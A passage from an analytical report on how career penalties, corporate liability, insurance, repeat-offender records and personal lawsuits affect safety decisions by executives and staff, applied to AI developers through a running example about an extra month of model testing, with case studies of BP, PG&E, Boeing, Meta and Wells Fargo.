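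More junior people seem to recover more easily. InvestmentNews' *Your pay could suffer in the wake of your company's corporate scandal* cites a study of financial advisers who left their jobs because of misconduct. Within a year, 44% had joined another firm, though often a less desirable one and at about 10% less pay.

Even people who had nothing to do with the misconduct can lose pay. Groysberg, Lin and Serafeim (2017), in *Does Financial Misconduct Affect the Future Compensation of Alumni Managers?*, used a search firm's records on 2,034 executives who changed jobs. Those who had left a company before its financial misconduct began earned less in their new jobs than otherwise similar executives, by nearly 4% according to The Week's *Executives at scandal-stained companies get paid less*. The gap was wider for people who had worked in finance or held senior posts. Groysberg and colleagues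 suggested that some employers find nothing wrong in a candidate's record but still offer less because they know rivals will hesitate to bid.

This is unfair to people who had already left, and it can't deter them, since they no longer influence the company. But current staff, who can still improve safety, might expect the same treatment. Suppose an engineer earns $1 million a year, plans to work for another 20 years, and would earn 4% less after a serious accident at her company. She would lose $800,000, nearly as much as the $1 million that someone who owns 0.01% of the company would lose from a $10 billion liability. The extra month of testing, which cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point, saves her $8,000 in expected pay.

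Unlike dismissal, this loss doesn't depend on anyone tracing the accident to her, so it still applies when many people share the decisions. Insurance doesn't reduce it either. The 4% may be too high for an AI engineer, however, because Groysberg and colleagues studied executives and found a weaker effect for older scandals.

### Directors who look away, and directors who act

Outside directors, who sit on a company's board but don't work there, tend to lose seats on other boards after misconduct at that company. Fich and Shivdasani (2007), in *Financial fraud, director reputation, and shareholder wealth*, studied companies whose shareholders had sued them for fraud. The outside directors left those boards no faster than usual, but they lost seats at other companies. They lost more when the alleged fraud was severe or when they had more responsibility for detecting it. Chicago Booth's *The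 Ramifications of Restatements* describes research finding that directors of companies that corrected their accounts lost seats on those companies' boards and on others.

For a person with no shares, the bracketed term in the model consists only of reputation and future posts. Anthropic's trustees are in roughly this position. A director with several other board seats also has those seats to protect, whatever the company's insurance covers.

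But directors can also damage their careers by forcing out a chief executive. Board Agenda's *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career* (2025) reports on Swiss research into large American listed companies, which found lasting harm to the reputations of directors who did so. This may discourage a board from dismissing anyone over a safety failure unless the failure is very public. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 soon left the board.

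### After accidents, recalls and pollution

Executives probably face a smaller career penalty after a safety failure than after fraud. Fraud harms shareholders, who elect the board, whereas an accident may harm outsiders. Regulators name the people behind a fraud and can bar them from senior posts. They can't revoke an engineer's licence to train AI models, because no licence is required. Fraud is also more clearly wrong than skipping optional tests.

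On the other hand, an accident that kills people may attract far more attention than false accounts. Colak, Korkeamäki and Meyer found in *ESG and CEO turnover around the world* that chief executives were significantly more likely to leave when media coverage of environmental, social or governance incidents reached extreme levels. This held even when the share price didn't fall, which suggests that boards were responding to something besides financial losses.

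The most precise estimate is for environmental violations. Lel (2023), in *Toxic CEOs, ESG Funds as Watchdogs, and the Labor Market Outcomes*, examined enforcement by the US Environmental Protection Agency between 2002 and 2020. A chief executive's chance of dismissal rose by 1.8 percentage points after enforcement, an increase of about a fifth. Within three years, these chief executives held 7.9% fewer seats on other companies' boards. Most of the effect appeared after 2010, the year of BP's oil spill, and it was stronger at companies with more socially responsible investors.

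The violations in this study cost companies an average of only $177,688 in penalties and required clean-up work. That is trivial for a listed company, so any effect on the chief executive's career must have come mainly from the violation itself. Lel also found smaller effects when measuring the size of the penalty rather than whether there was one. This supports the view that insuring companies against these costs would leave most of the harm to executives' careers in place. But two earlier studies of private lawsuits between 2000 and 2007 found that environmental claims had no effect on chief executives' jobs or outside board seats. Lel thought some of those lawsuits were frivolous and that investors had since come to care more about the environment.

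Ordinary turnover can inflate a figure such as 93%. The increase of 1.8 points implies that nearly 9% of chief executives lost their posts in a normal year. At that rate, about a third would leave anyway within 57 months, the average length of Karpoff and colleagues' enforcement cases.

Product recalls are closer to what an AI developer might face. Paik, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *CEO turnover after product-harm crises* that American companies were more likely to replace their chief executives after a recall. The link was stronger when the company had acted proactively or offered customers extensive remedies. Companies may take these steps mostly when the fault is serious, so the study doesn't prove that boards punish caution. But a chief executive who expects boards to punish it has a reason to delay a recall, or to restrict an AI model only when forced to.

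Evidence on whether executives suffer after data breaches is mixed. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, found that companies cut chief executives' bonuses after successful attacks and gave them weaker incentives to take risks. But researchers at Warwick Business School found that 41 American companies that had suffered breaches tended to raise executives' pay over the next five years and were no more likely than other companies to fire the chief executive, according to CIO's *Firms pay CEOs more, shareholders less in wake of data breach*. With a sample this small, the study could easily have missed a modest rise in dismissals, but not one as large as in the fraud cases.

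These differences matter a great deal for the manager in the running example, who owns 0.01% of the company and has $5 million in future earnings to lose. The table uses the dismissal rates from three of the studies as the chance that an accident costs the manager those earnings. It shows the highest cost of delay to the company at which the manager would still accept the extra month of testing. As before, the insurer pays half of the liability and ignores testing.

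| Chance that an accident costs the manager the job | Limit without insurance | Limit with insurance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93%, as for people whom regulators named over fraud | $565 million | $515 million | 9% |
| 39%, as in Amiram and colleagues' broader sample | $295 million | $245 million | 17% |
| 1.8%, as for chief executives after environmental violations | $109 million | $59 million | 46% |

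The first two rates are too high for this purpose because they include people who would have left anyway. The third is probably too low, since a $10 billion accident would anger a board much more than a $177,688 violation. The claim that insurance hardly matters seems right in the first row but wrong in the third, and nobody has measured where AI developers fall between them.

Insurance may also reduce the career penalty a little. Karpoff and colleagues found that managers were more likely to lose their jobs when the misconduct cost shareholders more. Insurance would make little difference after a fraud, but if an AI accident harmed only third parties and the company kept its customers, an insurer that paid half of the liability could save an executive's job.

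### Founders and the people below them

Founders are harder to dismiss than hired executives, even at companies where they lack special voting rights. Leone and Liu (2010), in *Accounting Irregularities and Executive Turnover in Founder-Managed Firms*, compared 96 newly public companies that had accounting irregularities with similar companies that had none. When irregularities came to light, companies fired 29% of founder chief executives and 49% of other chief executives, according to the magazine *CFO*. Kowalewski, Majda-Kariozen and Socha (2019), in *Founder Involvement in CEO Turnover*, studied 484 changes of chief executive and found that poorly performing founders were less likely to lose their jobs than poorly performing outsiders.

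The blame often falls on someone other than the chief executive. In Leone and Liu's sample, companies run by a founder fired the finance chief more than 80% of the time, compared with about 65% for the whole sample. When the founder kept the job, the finance chief left in about 60% of cases, twice the rate at companies where a hired chief executive stayed. Finance chiefs fired by founder-led companies were less likely to face SEC action and more likely to find another job. Leone and Liu took this as a sign that many were scapegoats.

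In 2006 Bradley Harris, the finance chief of GMH Community Trust, warned the directors in a memo about pressure from his boss to adopt aggressive accounting. The board's audit committee concluded that nobody had done anything wrong. The company then fired Harris on the same day it announced that it would correct its accounts.

Anthropic is also newly public, and its founders' special share gives them far more formal protection than most founders in the study had. If the pattern holds at AI developers, a founder who overrules a request for four more weeks of testing is less likely to be dismissed than the head of the team that made the request. The founder would mainly lose share value and reputation. Dismissing the head of safety could even help the founder by suggesting to the public that the company has dealt with the problem.

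### Researchers with other offers

Skilled AI researchers may have little to fear from dismissal because other companies want to hire them, as Microsoft did during OpenAI's crisis in 2023. A researcher who can replace a lost salary within weeks mainly risks losing unvested stock and some reputation. No study has yet tracked researchers' pay after an accident at an AI developer, so it isn't known whether rivals would hesitate to hire someone from the team responsible.

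Employees who can easily change jobs can also punish a careless employer by leaving. Tuck School of Business' *Corporate Scandals Increase Employee Turnover, Study Finds* describes research by Mark DesJardine and Forrest Briscoe on 735 large American companies from 2013 to 2020. They used LinkedIn records to track employees after regulators penalised their employers for harming customers, workers or other non-shareholders. Staff at every level became more likely to leave, often for companies in the same industry with cleaner records.

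But the average effect was small. Penalties worth 5% of a company's annual revenue raised staff turnover by 3.93%, so a company that normally loses 100 people a year would lose about 104. At Anthropic's recent rate of revenue, such a penalty would be roughly $3.4 billion. The effect might be larger at an AI developer, where many people joined because they care about safety and a few departures can hold up important research.

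### When the penalty falls on the person who objects

An employee can also lose a job for raising safety concerns. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued it and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the allegations. Kim says he repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety, particularly in its chatbot Grok. He alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, resisted safety measures that Musk expected the company to adopt, and fired him in September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety.

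This is Kim's account, and neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment. Kim has since become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, so losing the job didn't end his career. Reuters didn't report what he earns there or how much stock he gave up.

If objecting can get an employee fired, she risks her job whether she objects or stays silent, because an accident could also lead to her dismissal. Suppose an engineer who owns 0.01% of the company would lose $2 million in unvested stock if dismissed, and would certainly be dismissed after an accident. The extra month of testing then saves her $20,000 in expected stock and another $10,000 on the shares she already owns. She does better financially by staying silent if she thinks that insisting on the month carries more than a 1.5% chance of dismissal. If an insurer pays half of the company's liability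 and ignores testing, that threshold falls only to 1.25%. A lawsuit like Kim's, whether or not he wins, could easily lead her to think the chance of dismissal is much higher.

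## Large penalties after which the conduct continued

Several large companies have paid heavily for one failure and then caused another within a few years. If penalties and dismissals make companies careful, these companies should have been especially careful after the first failure. There are good records for four of them, showing what the first failure cost, who had made the decisions and what happened to those people.

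### BP: Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) called it the worst industrial accident in the United States since 1990 and found safety deficiencies at every level of the company. The Board reported that everyone who died was in or near temporary trailers, some only 121 feet from a drum that vented flammable liquid.

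BP's criminal fine was $50 million, about 0.2% of its 2007 profit. It also set aside roughly $2 billion for victims' claims, or a tenth of a year's profit. In the early 1990s, BP had largely stopped buying outside insurance for its biggest losses, so its shareholders bore nearly all of these costs, and moral hazard from insurance can't explain why the conduct continued.

Senior people had made some of the important choices. Executives ordered budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and again in 2004, according to the NZ Herald, and the refinery had three fatal accidents in the year before the explosion. BP disputed that the cuts had harmed safety. Audits that began in 2002 had found serious problems, and executives in London had received the findings, EHS Today's *CSB* reported. BP's chief executive, John Browne, left in 2007 for reasons unrelated to the refinery. John Manzoni, the executive in charge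 of refining, left the same year to run a Canadian oil company and later became chief executive of Britain's civil service.

BP promised widespread safety improvements, but five years later the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and killed 11 people. One of the board's investigators saw an "eerie resemblance" between the two disasters, according to Insurance Journal (2012). BP and Transocean, which operated the rig, had focused on workers' injury rates and too little on the danger of a blowout. Transocean gave its top managers safety bonuses for the year of the disaster, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012).

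BP already used a more thorough safety system in the North Sea, where Norway and Britain required it, but not in the Gulf of Mexico. Najmedin Meshkati, an engineering professor who had worked on another inquiry into the spill, told the newspaper that BP's exploration and production business had a separate culture from refining. So $2 billion of liability in refining did less for safety in exploration and production than the Norwegian and British rules did.

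The second disaster cost BP about $65 billion. BP's new chief executive, Tony Hayward, who had run exploration and production before his promotion, lost his job within months but left with a year's salary of about £1 million and a pension of roughly £600,000 a year. Besides charging the two men from the rig, prosecutors charged a third BP employee with concealing how much oil was leaking. A jury acquitted him, as Buell noted.

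### Pacific Gas and Electric: San Bruno and the Camp Fire

A gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, exploded in San Bruno in 2010, killing eight people and injuring 58. In 2015, California's utility regulator imposed a $1.6 billion penalty, more than PG&E's profit for the previous year, and made shareholders pay it. A jury later convicted the company of five violations of pipeline safety law, for which it paid a $3 million fine, according to Admati and colleagues.

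The defective section of pipe dated from 1956, and PG&E's records described it wrongly. Most of the people responsible for installing it had probably retired long before the penalty. Peter Darbee, the chief executive at the time of the explosion, retired in 2011 with a package worth about $35 million, and prosecutors charged no individuals.

In November 2018, while PG&E was on probation for the pipeline offences, a worn hook broke on a nearly century-old transmission line and started the Camp Fire. The company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter and paid less than $3.5 million, the most the law allowed. When the probation ended in 2022, the supervising judge called the company's record a "crime spree". Three months later, PG&E agreed to pay more than $55 million to avoid prosecution over two further wildfires.

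PG&E's chief executive, Geisha Williams, had previously run its electricity business. She resigned two months after the fire, with about $2.5 million in severance. Most of the financial cost was dealt with in bankruptcy. PG&E agreed to wildfire settlements of $25.5 billion, and its insurance for that year could cover about 5% of that amount. It promised individual victims $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares, but they eventually received only about 70% of what they were owed. The existing shareholders kept part of the company. California also set up a $21 billion fund for future wildfires, and customers are paying for half of it.

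The pipeline penalty gave PG&E a reason to fix its pipelines, and PG&E had to spend much of the money on that work. It gave PG&E less reason to make its power lines safer. Hotter and drier weather had also made a broken hook on a power line far more dangerous, so PG&E could have taken as much care as before and still caused more harm.

### Boeing: the 737 MAX crashes and the door plug

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had made false statements to the aviation regulator and to airlines about the aircraft's safety and the training pilots needed. It settled with the Justice Department in 2021 for $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation, including $1.77 billion for airlines that had bought the aircraft and $500 million for a victims' fund.

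The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, equal to the settlement's estimate of what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. If Boeing had thought it had only a one-in-three chance of being caught, the penalty would have had to exceed $730 million to outweigh that saving. But the grounding of the aircraft had already cost Boeing more than $20 billion, over 80 times the penalty. Anyone at Boeing who cared about the share price had a strong reason to avoid another safety crisis, whatever the Justice Department did.

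Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 under a chief executive who retired before the crashes. His successor, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job in December 2019. He gave up about $15 million in stock but kept pay and pension benefits worth about $62 million. The government prosecuted only one person, a former test pilot named Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in less than two hours. Boeing had supplied information that led to the charges and received credit for cooperating. Admati and colleagues suspected that prosecutors might have reached more senior people if they had relied on their own investigation.

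On January 5, 2024, two days before the settlement was due to expire, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Federal investigators found that four bolts were missing. Factory workers had removed the panel to make a repair, but Boeing had no record of the removal, so the investigators couldn't establish who had failed to replace the bolts.

The Justice Department then decided that Boeing had broken its promise to improve compliance, which Boeing disputed. In July 2024 the company agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal. The department settled without a guilty plea in May 2025. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge because he had no authority to refuse, although he disagreed that dismissal was in the public interest.

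David Calhoun, who ran Boeing when the panel blew off and left later in 2024, had sat on its board since 2009, so he already had some familiarity with its problems. But the people on the factory floor had probably played no part in deceiving the regulator. The second failure was not a repeat of the first, though the two may share a cause, such as pressure to deliver aircraft quickly.

### Meta: the $5 billion privacy penalty

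In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook, now Meta. It found that the company had broken a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their personal information. The penalty was about 9% of the company's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit.

Facebook's shares rose 1.8% on the day of the announcement, according to Coffee. That added about $10 billion to the company's value, twice the penalty. Facebook had told investors in April to expect a penalty of between $3 billion and $5 billion, so the rise in July shows only that the settlement was no worse than they had feared, not that they thought the penalty was trivial.

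Of the four companies, Meta is the most like an AI developer whose founder controls the votes. Mark Zuckerberg had been in charge throughout and kept his job. He owned about 13% of the company, so the penalty cost him roughly $650 million. Premise 3, that little of the cost reaches the people who decide, was therefore false for him. But his stake also gave him about 13% of whatever the company earned from collecting personal data. The settlement also required him to certify personally that the company was complying, and he could face penalties for a false certification regardless of how many shares he owned.

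The evidence that Meta's conduct continued is weaker than in the other cases. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of letting app developers keep access to some private data until mid-2020 and of misleading parents about a messaging app for children. Meta denied breaking the FTC's order. Ireland's data regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion the same year for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but many other companies faced the same conflict between European and American law. Meta also paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 over facial recognition, mostly for conduct before 2019.

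| Company | Cost of the first failure | Who was in charge at the next one |
|---|---|---|
| BP | About a tenth of a year's profit | A new chief executive from a different division |
| PG&E | More than a year's profit | The third chief executive since the explosion began the inquiry |
| Boeing | About two years' profit | A director since before the crashes |
| Meta | About a quarter of a year's profit | The same founder |

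The size of the cost explains little about why the conduct continued. PG&E and Boeing lost far more relative to profit than BP and Meta did, and still failed again. At all four companies, shareholders bore most of the cost of the first failure. At BP and PG&E, most of the people held responsible for the second failure had taken over after the first.

### Wells Fargo: a cap on growth

Wells Fargo staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank fired 5,300 of these employees. Regulators fined the bank $185 million in 2016, less than 1% of that year's profit. They later went further, which sets this case apart from the other four.

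But senior executives faced large personal penalties this time. The chief executive, John Stumpf, retired, and the board cancelled or took back about $69 million of his pay and about $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches. A bank regulator later fined each of them around $17 million and banned them from the industry. Tolstedt also pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation.

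In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from holding more assets than it had at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, until it fixed its controls. The cap lasted until June 2025. By the end of 2024, Wells Fargo's rival JPMorgan Chase had grown from $2.5 trillion in assets to $4 trillion.

Once a company has paid a fine, its managers can't recover the money, so only the prospect of another fine can influence them. A cap, by contrast, costs the company money every day until it fixes the problem. If the cap reduces profit by $3 billion a year (an invented figure), managers who finish the work a year early save it $3 billion. They have this incentive even if they think another scandal is unlikely, and no liability insurer will cover the lost profit.

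The cap also affected people who had nothing to do with the false accounts. Soon after the Federal Reserve lifted the cap, Charles Scharf, who joined as chief executive in 2019, received a special award that included $30 million of stock. The bank also marked the cap's removal by giving each of its roughly 215,000 full-time employees $2,000.

It's less clear how well the cap worked. Wells Fargo took more than seven years to get it lifted. In 2022 another regulator ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion over mishandled loans and accounts, and some of the mishandling had continued under the cap. Several penalties also came within a few years of each other, so nobody can say how much of the eventual improvement was due to the cap rather than to lost pay or new managers.

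A similar penalty for an AI developer might forbid larger training runs until an outside reviewer accepted its safeguards. In the running example, where a month's delay costs $850 million, a three-month ban would cost the company $2.55 billion, and the employee who owns 0.01% would lose $255,000. Race pressure would then favour safety work, since finishing it would be the fastest way to end the ban. The developer would also have a strong reason to hide anything that might prolong the ban.

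### What a second failure can show

These four cases are poor evidence that penalties don't work, because this section includes only companies that failed again. A company that paid a large penalty and then behaved well for twenty years would rarely be investigated, and nobody could identify the people who would have died if it had failed again.

Suppose 200 companies each have a 10% chance of committing a serious offence each year. After ten years, about 130 of them will have offended at least once. Now suppose each has just paid a penalty that halves the yearly chance to 5%. About 80 will still offend within ten years. Someone could write a long, accurate book about those 80 repeat offenders, even though the penalties had kept about 50 other companies from reoffending.

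Large companies also have more opportunities to fail. If a plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, a company with one plant will probably go decades without any. A company with 50 equally safe plants has a 39% chance of at least one in any given year. The same applies to AI developers. A company that runs thousands of tests a week will have more incidents than one that runs ten, even if it takes more care over each test.

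An improved record after a penalty also doesn't prove that the penalty worked. Companies tend to receive penalties after an unusually bad run, part of which is bad luck, so their record will often improve afterwards even if nothing has changed inside the company. BP had no other accident on the scale of Deepwater Horizon in the following fifteen years, which may be due to the $65 billion the accident cost the company, stricter regulation of offshore drilling, or luck.

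Penalties may also have most of their effect on companies other than the one penalized. In a 2005 study of American pulp and paper mills, the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that after a regulator fined one mill for water pollution, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of the effect came from mills learning that the regulator was serious about enforcement, so a researcher who followed only the fined mill would have missed it. The fines were small, though, and because the mills regularly reported their pollution, violations were far easier to detect than careless testing of an AI model.

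The cases show that a large financial loss is not enough by itself to change a company's conduct. PG&E had lost more than a year's profit and still left a worn hook on an old line. The cases also suggest that a company may apply the lesson only to the kind of hazard that caused the loss. Money lost over pipelines drew attention to pipelines. Similarly, an AI developer that has to pay for the harm from a cyberattack by its agents might secure its test environments while neglecting how its chatbot treats distressed users.

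### How often companies offend again

Counting repeat offenders avoids the bias of picking only the worst cases. Most such counts cover companies that settled with the US Justice Department, often through a deferred prosecution agreement. Under such an agreement, the company pays a penalty and promises reforms, and prosecutors drop the charges after a few years if it keeps its promises. A non-prosecution agreement is similar, but prosecutors file no charges.

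In October 2021, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled before (*Speech by Deputy Attorney General Monaco on Corporate Criminal Enforcement*). She wondered whether companies had come to see these settlements as a cost of doing business, and told prosecutors to consider a company's whole record. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform (2022), a business lobby, objected that data didn't appear to support her new policies.

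Shirley's *Crime and Punishment* (2023) counted 212 settlements by listed American companies between 2001 and 2018. Twenty-two of the companies, about 12%, settled more than once, and JPMorgan Chase settled four times. The rate is lower for foreign bribery, where *How Big Is the Risk of FCPA Recidivism?* (Today's General Counsel, 2021) counted 13 repeat offenders among 240 companies, or about 5%.

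*Soft on Corporate Crime* (Claypool, 2019), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, found 38 companies that faced new criminal enforcement after one of these agreements. Of those, 36 had appeared on a list of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies. Claypool took this as a sign that prosecutors go easy on big companies, but it could also be because big companies have more staff who might break the law. The stronger evidence of leniency is that prosecutors took action over a breach only seven times across 535 agreements, although 12 of the 38 companies had faced new enforcement before an earlier agreement expired.

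Earlier deferred prosecution agreements don't necessarily make a company's next penalty heavier, either. *Recidivist Organizational Offenders and the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Byars, 2025) points out that federal sentencing rules require a tougher sentence for a person who has previously had such an agreement, but not for a company.

All these figures leave out misconduct that nobody prosecuted. Coffee cited a study of several multinationals' internal records that found at least two cases of misconduct per company each week. Most were presumably minor, but even a small fraction of them would outnumber the cases prosecutors see. He also cited a finding that criminal fines on listed companies between 2001 and 2012 averaged 0.04% of their market value. For a developer worth $850 billion, that would be $340 million, well under half the cost of a month's delay in the running example.

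Lund and Sarin (2021), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, tried to make up for the missing cases with complaints from consumers and whistleblowers and banks' reports of suspicious activity. Over about a decade, prosecution became less likely and fines on companies grew, while these complaints and reports increased. That fits the view that larger fines are a poor substitute for prosecuting people. But people may also have become more willing to complain, especially once whistleblowers could earn rewards.

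*Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time. Many companies offended occasionally, some constantly and others never. This variation is evidence against treating BP or PG&E as typical. It doesn't show whether penalties change conduct, because differences in size and industry might produce the same pattern even if penalties had no effect.

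### When companies did change

Shirley compared companies' conduct before and after their first settlement. Those with deferred or non-prosecution agreements became less likely to face another criminal prosecution or an accounting case. Companies that pleaded guilty showed no similar improvement. The agreements usually require specific reforms and often an outside monitor, which may explain the difference. But Shirley acknowledged that prosecutors may also offer them to companies that were already likely to reform.

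Companies with these agreements also became more likely to break other federal, state and local regulations. Shirley cited research by Gallo and colleagues that may explain part of this. It found that violations fell while a monitor was present and rose again after the monitor left. If so, people responded more to having their work checked than to a past penalty.

Lenient settlements may even encourage misconduct. In one of Admati and colleagues' numerical examples, a company can get a discount on its fine by reporting itself. With a high fine and no discount, its misconduct does 7.9 units of harm on average. A 90% discount raises that to 11.6, because the company plans to confess later and breaks the law more until then. When the fine is a quarter as high, the same discount reduces harm slightly, from 17.3 to 17.0, because the misconduct ends sooner. Cutting the fine raised harm far more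 than offering the discount did, which is a reason to keep penalties high even if they often seem to fail.

Exxon is the best-known company that reformed after a disaster. Its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and the clean-up and government settlements cost it more than $3 billion. Exxon then built a new company-wide safety management system, which the national commission on Deepwater Horizon later singled out for praise, according to the Belfer Center. Liability must have helped get executives' attention, but so did public outrage and the prospect of stricter laws, and Exxon's leaders faced all three at once.

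American anaesthetists, who faced some of the highest malpractice premiums in medicine in the early 1980s, are a clearer example. Their professional society studied insurers' files on past claims, found that many patients had died because nobody noticed they had stopped getting oxygen, and promoted better monitoring. Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted monitoring standards after their insurer noticed how much anaesthesia claims cost. Patient deaths and premiums both fell.

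New monitoring technology explains some of the improvement. But the case differs from the corporate ones because many anaesthetists paid their own premiums, so the person watching the patient bore the cost every year, whether or not they had ever harmed anyone. Anaesthetists also knew what to do, because they could see from the claims files which precaution was missing. At an AI developer, the engineer looking at the odd test results pays no premium and has no files of past disasters from which to judge whether another four weeks of testing would help.

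## Suing executives personally, and who pays

A patient can sue an anaesthetist personally, and injured people, shareholders and prosecutors can in principle take the leaders of an AI developer to court personally too. An executive owes the full amount of a judgment against them, so it isn't multiplied by s, the fraction of the company they own. In the running example, where a month's delay costs the company $850 million, an executive with 0.01% of the shares is better off launching. If they were certain to owe $7.5 million personally after an accident, that would cancel the advantage, as would a career penalty of the same size. In practice, executives hardly ever pay such a sum.

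### Four routes to a leader's own money

An injured person can sue anyone whose own carelessness helped cause the harm. To hold a chief executive liable, the plaintiff has to show that the executive took part in the careless conduct, for example by ordering the launch over the testing team's objections. Running the company isn't enough. If the testing team's odd results never reached the chief executive, the claim is weak.

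Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Any money won in such a suit, called a derivative suit, goes to the company. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the 1996 *Caremark* decision set the standard. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Ordinary carelessness doesn't breach this duty.

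Judges dismissed most of these claims early until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019, which concerned contaminated ice cream that had killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the board allegedly had no committee or regular process for food safety, the central risk for a company that made only ice cream. In 2023 a Delaware judge ruled in a case about McDonald's that officers also have a duty of oversight, generally within their own areas. The head of safety at an AI developer could therefore have this duty. But under *Marchand*, the boards mainly at risk are those with no process at all. OpenAI's advisory group and safety committee would count as a process even if they missed the danger. *Caremark* claims also usually concern broken laws, and skipping optional tests is usually legal.

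Investors can also sue over what a company told them. Correia and Klausner write in *Are Securities Class Actions "Supplemental" to SEC Enforcement?* that investors generally have to prove that a misstatement was important, that it caused their losses, and that it was deliberate or extremely reckless. After a public offering, they can sue an individual over a misstatement that was only negligent. Anthropic's directors could face this easier claim since the company listed in November, but only if its filing misled investors. Investors have no such claim if a developer tests too little but admits it.

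The last route is criminal prosecution. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with a rodent-infested warehouse in Baltimore. He had told subordinates to deal with the problem, but in 1975 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent the violation and hadn't done so. Prosecutors don't have to prove that an officer in this position knew about the violation, though being powerless to prevent it is a defence. Park's fine was $250. The rule comes from food and drug law, and courts have also applied it under some environmental statutes. But it applies only where there is an underlying offence, and no general American law makes it a crime to test an AI model too little.

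Without a rule like Park's, prosecutors can struggle to find anyone to charge. *Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* (2025), a law student's argument for punishing individuals instead of companies, cites PG&E's guilty plea over the Camp Fire. The chief executive who took responsibility in court had no connection with the company when the fire happened. His predecessor was in charge then but had presumably done nothing that met the definition of manslaughter or arson.

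### Indemnification and directors' and officers' insurance

Indemnification is a company's promise to pay the legal costs and liabilities of its directors, officers or staff. It usually covers those who acted in good faith. Directors' and officers' insurance pays claims made against a company's leaders as individuals, or repays the company for covering them. The company normally buys the policy, which typically has three parts.

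| Part of the policy | When it pays |
|---|---|
| Side A | The company can't pay for its leaders, because it is insolvent or the law forbids it |
| Side B | The company has paid for its leaders and wants the money back |
| Side C | Investors sue the company itself over its shares or other securities |

Side A insurance matters most for oversight claims. Delaware doesn't let a company pay its directors' share of a derivative settlement, because the company would be paying itself, but an insurer may pay it.

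*Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) looked for every case in which outside directors of American listed companies had paid damages or legal expenses themselves. It found 13 in 25 years, only one of them after a trial. The largest payment it describes followed the collapse of WorldCom, a telecommunications company, whose twelve outside directors paid $24.75 million, or about $2 million each. Ten Enron directors paid $13 million to settle with investors. In both cases, the lead plaintiff had insisted on personal payments.

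Executives have less legal protection than outside directors, but they rarely pay either. Correia and Klausner examined 878 securities class actions that settled, and individuals contributed to the settlement in only 43 (4.9%). The Securities and Exchange Commission made individuals pay much more often, fining at least one person in 205 of its 297 cases. The median fine was only $75,000 per person, though 101 cases also ended with someone permanently barred from leading a listed company.

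In 196 instances, the commission penalised individuals and investors sued over the same conduct. Individuals paid towards the investors' settlement in only 24 of them, so a lack of culpable people can't explain why investors collect so little from executives. Correia and Klausner blamed the incentives to settle. Executives' insurance doesn't cover serious misconduct that a plaintiff proves at trial, so an executive who loses could face ruin. The plaintiffs' lawyers also don't want to lose the insurance money, and they typically receive 25% to 30% of whatever the investors recover, whoever pays it. The chief executive also strongly influences whether the company agrees to settle.

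These lawsuits still hurt executives in other ways. Correia and Klausner found that CEOs and CFOs often lost their jobs after a class action, and that those who left were less likely to find a comparable job at a listed company. Black and colleagues thought that outside directors had more to fear from lost time, aggravation and damage to their reputations than from having to pay.

### When the protection runs out

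Black and colleagues thought outside directors with good insurance were at serious risk of having to pay personally mainly in a "perfect storm", where the company is insolvent, the likely damages exceed what it and its insurers can pay, investors have an unusually strong claim, and the people most at fault are rich enough to be worth pursuing. Even then, extra Side A cover that the directors don't share with the company or its managers may protect them.

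An AI catastrophe could come close to this description. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion from the public, so investors could have a very large claim if its filing was misleading. Executives would then be most likely to have to pay personally when the company was judgment-proof and its own liability no longer deterred it. But a founder's fortune is mostly shares, which would be nearly worthless by then, so the plaintiffs would have to pursue whatever the founder had already turned into cash, including money from tender offers.

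### The Boeing and Meta settlements

Two of the largest oversight settlements followed the kind of misconduct that leaders are supposed to pay for. After the 737 MAX crashes, pension funds sued Boeing's directors for neglecting safety. The judge refused to dismiss the case and said the board had missed a "red flag", according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021). The directors' insurers paid the full $237.5 million, so neither the directors nor Boeing paid anything, according to AP's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021). A judge approved the deal in February 2022.

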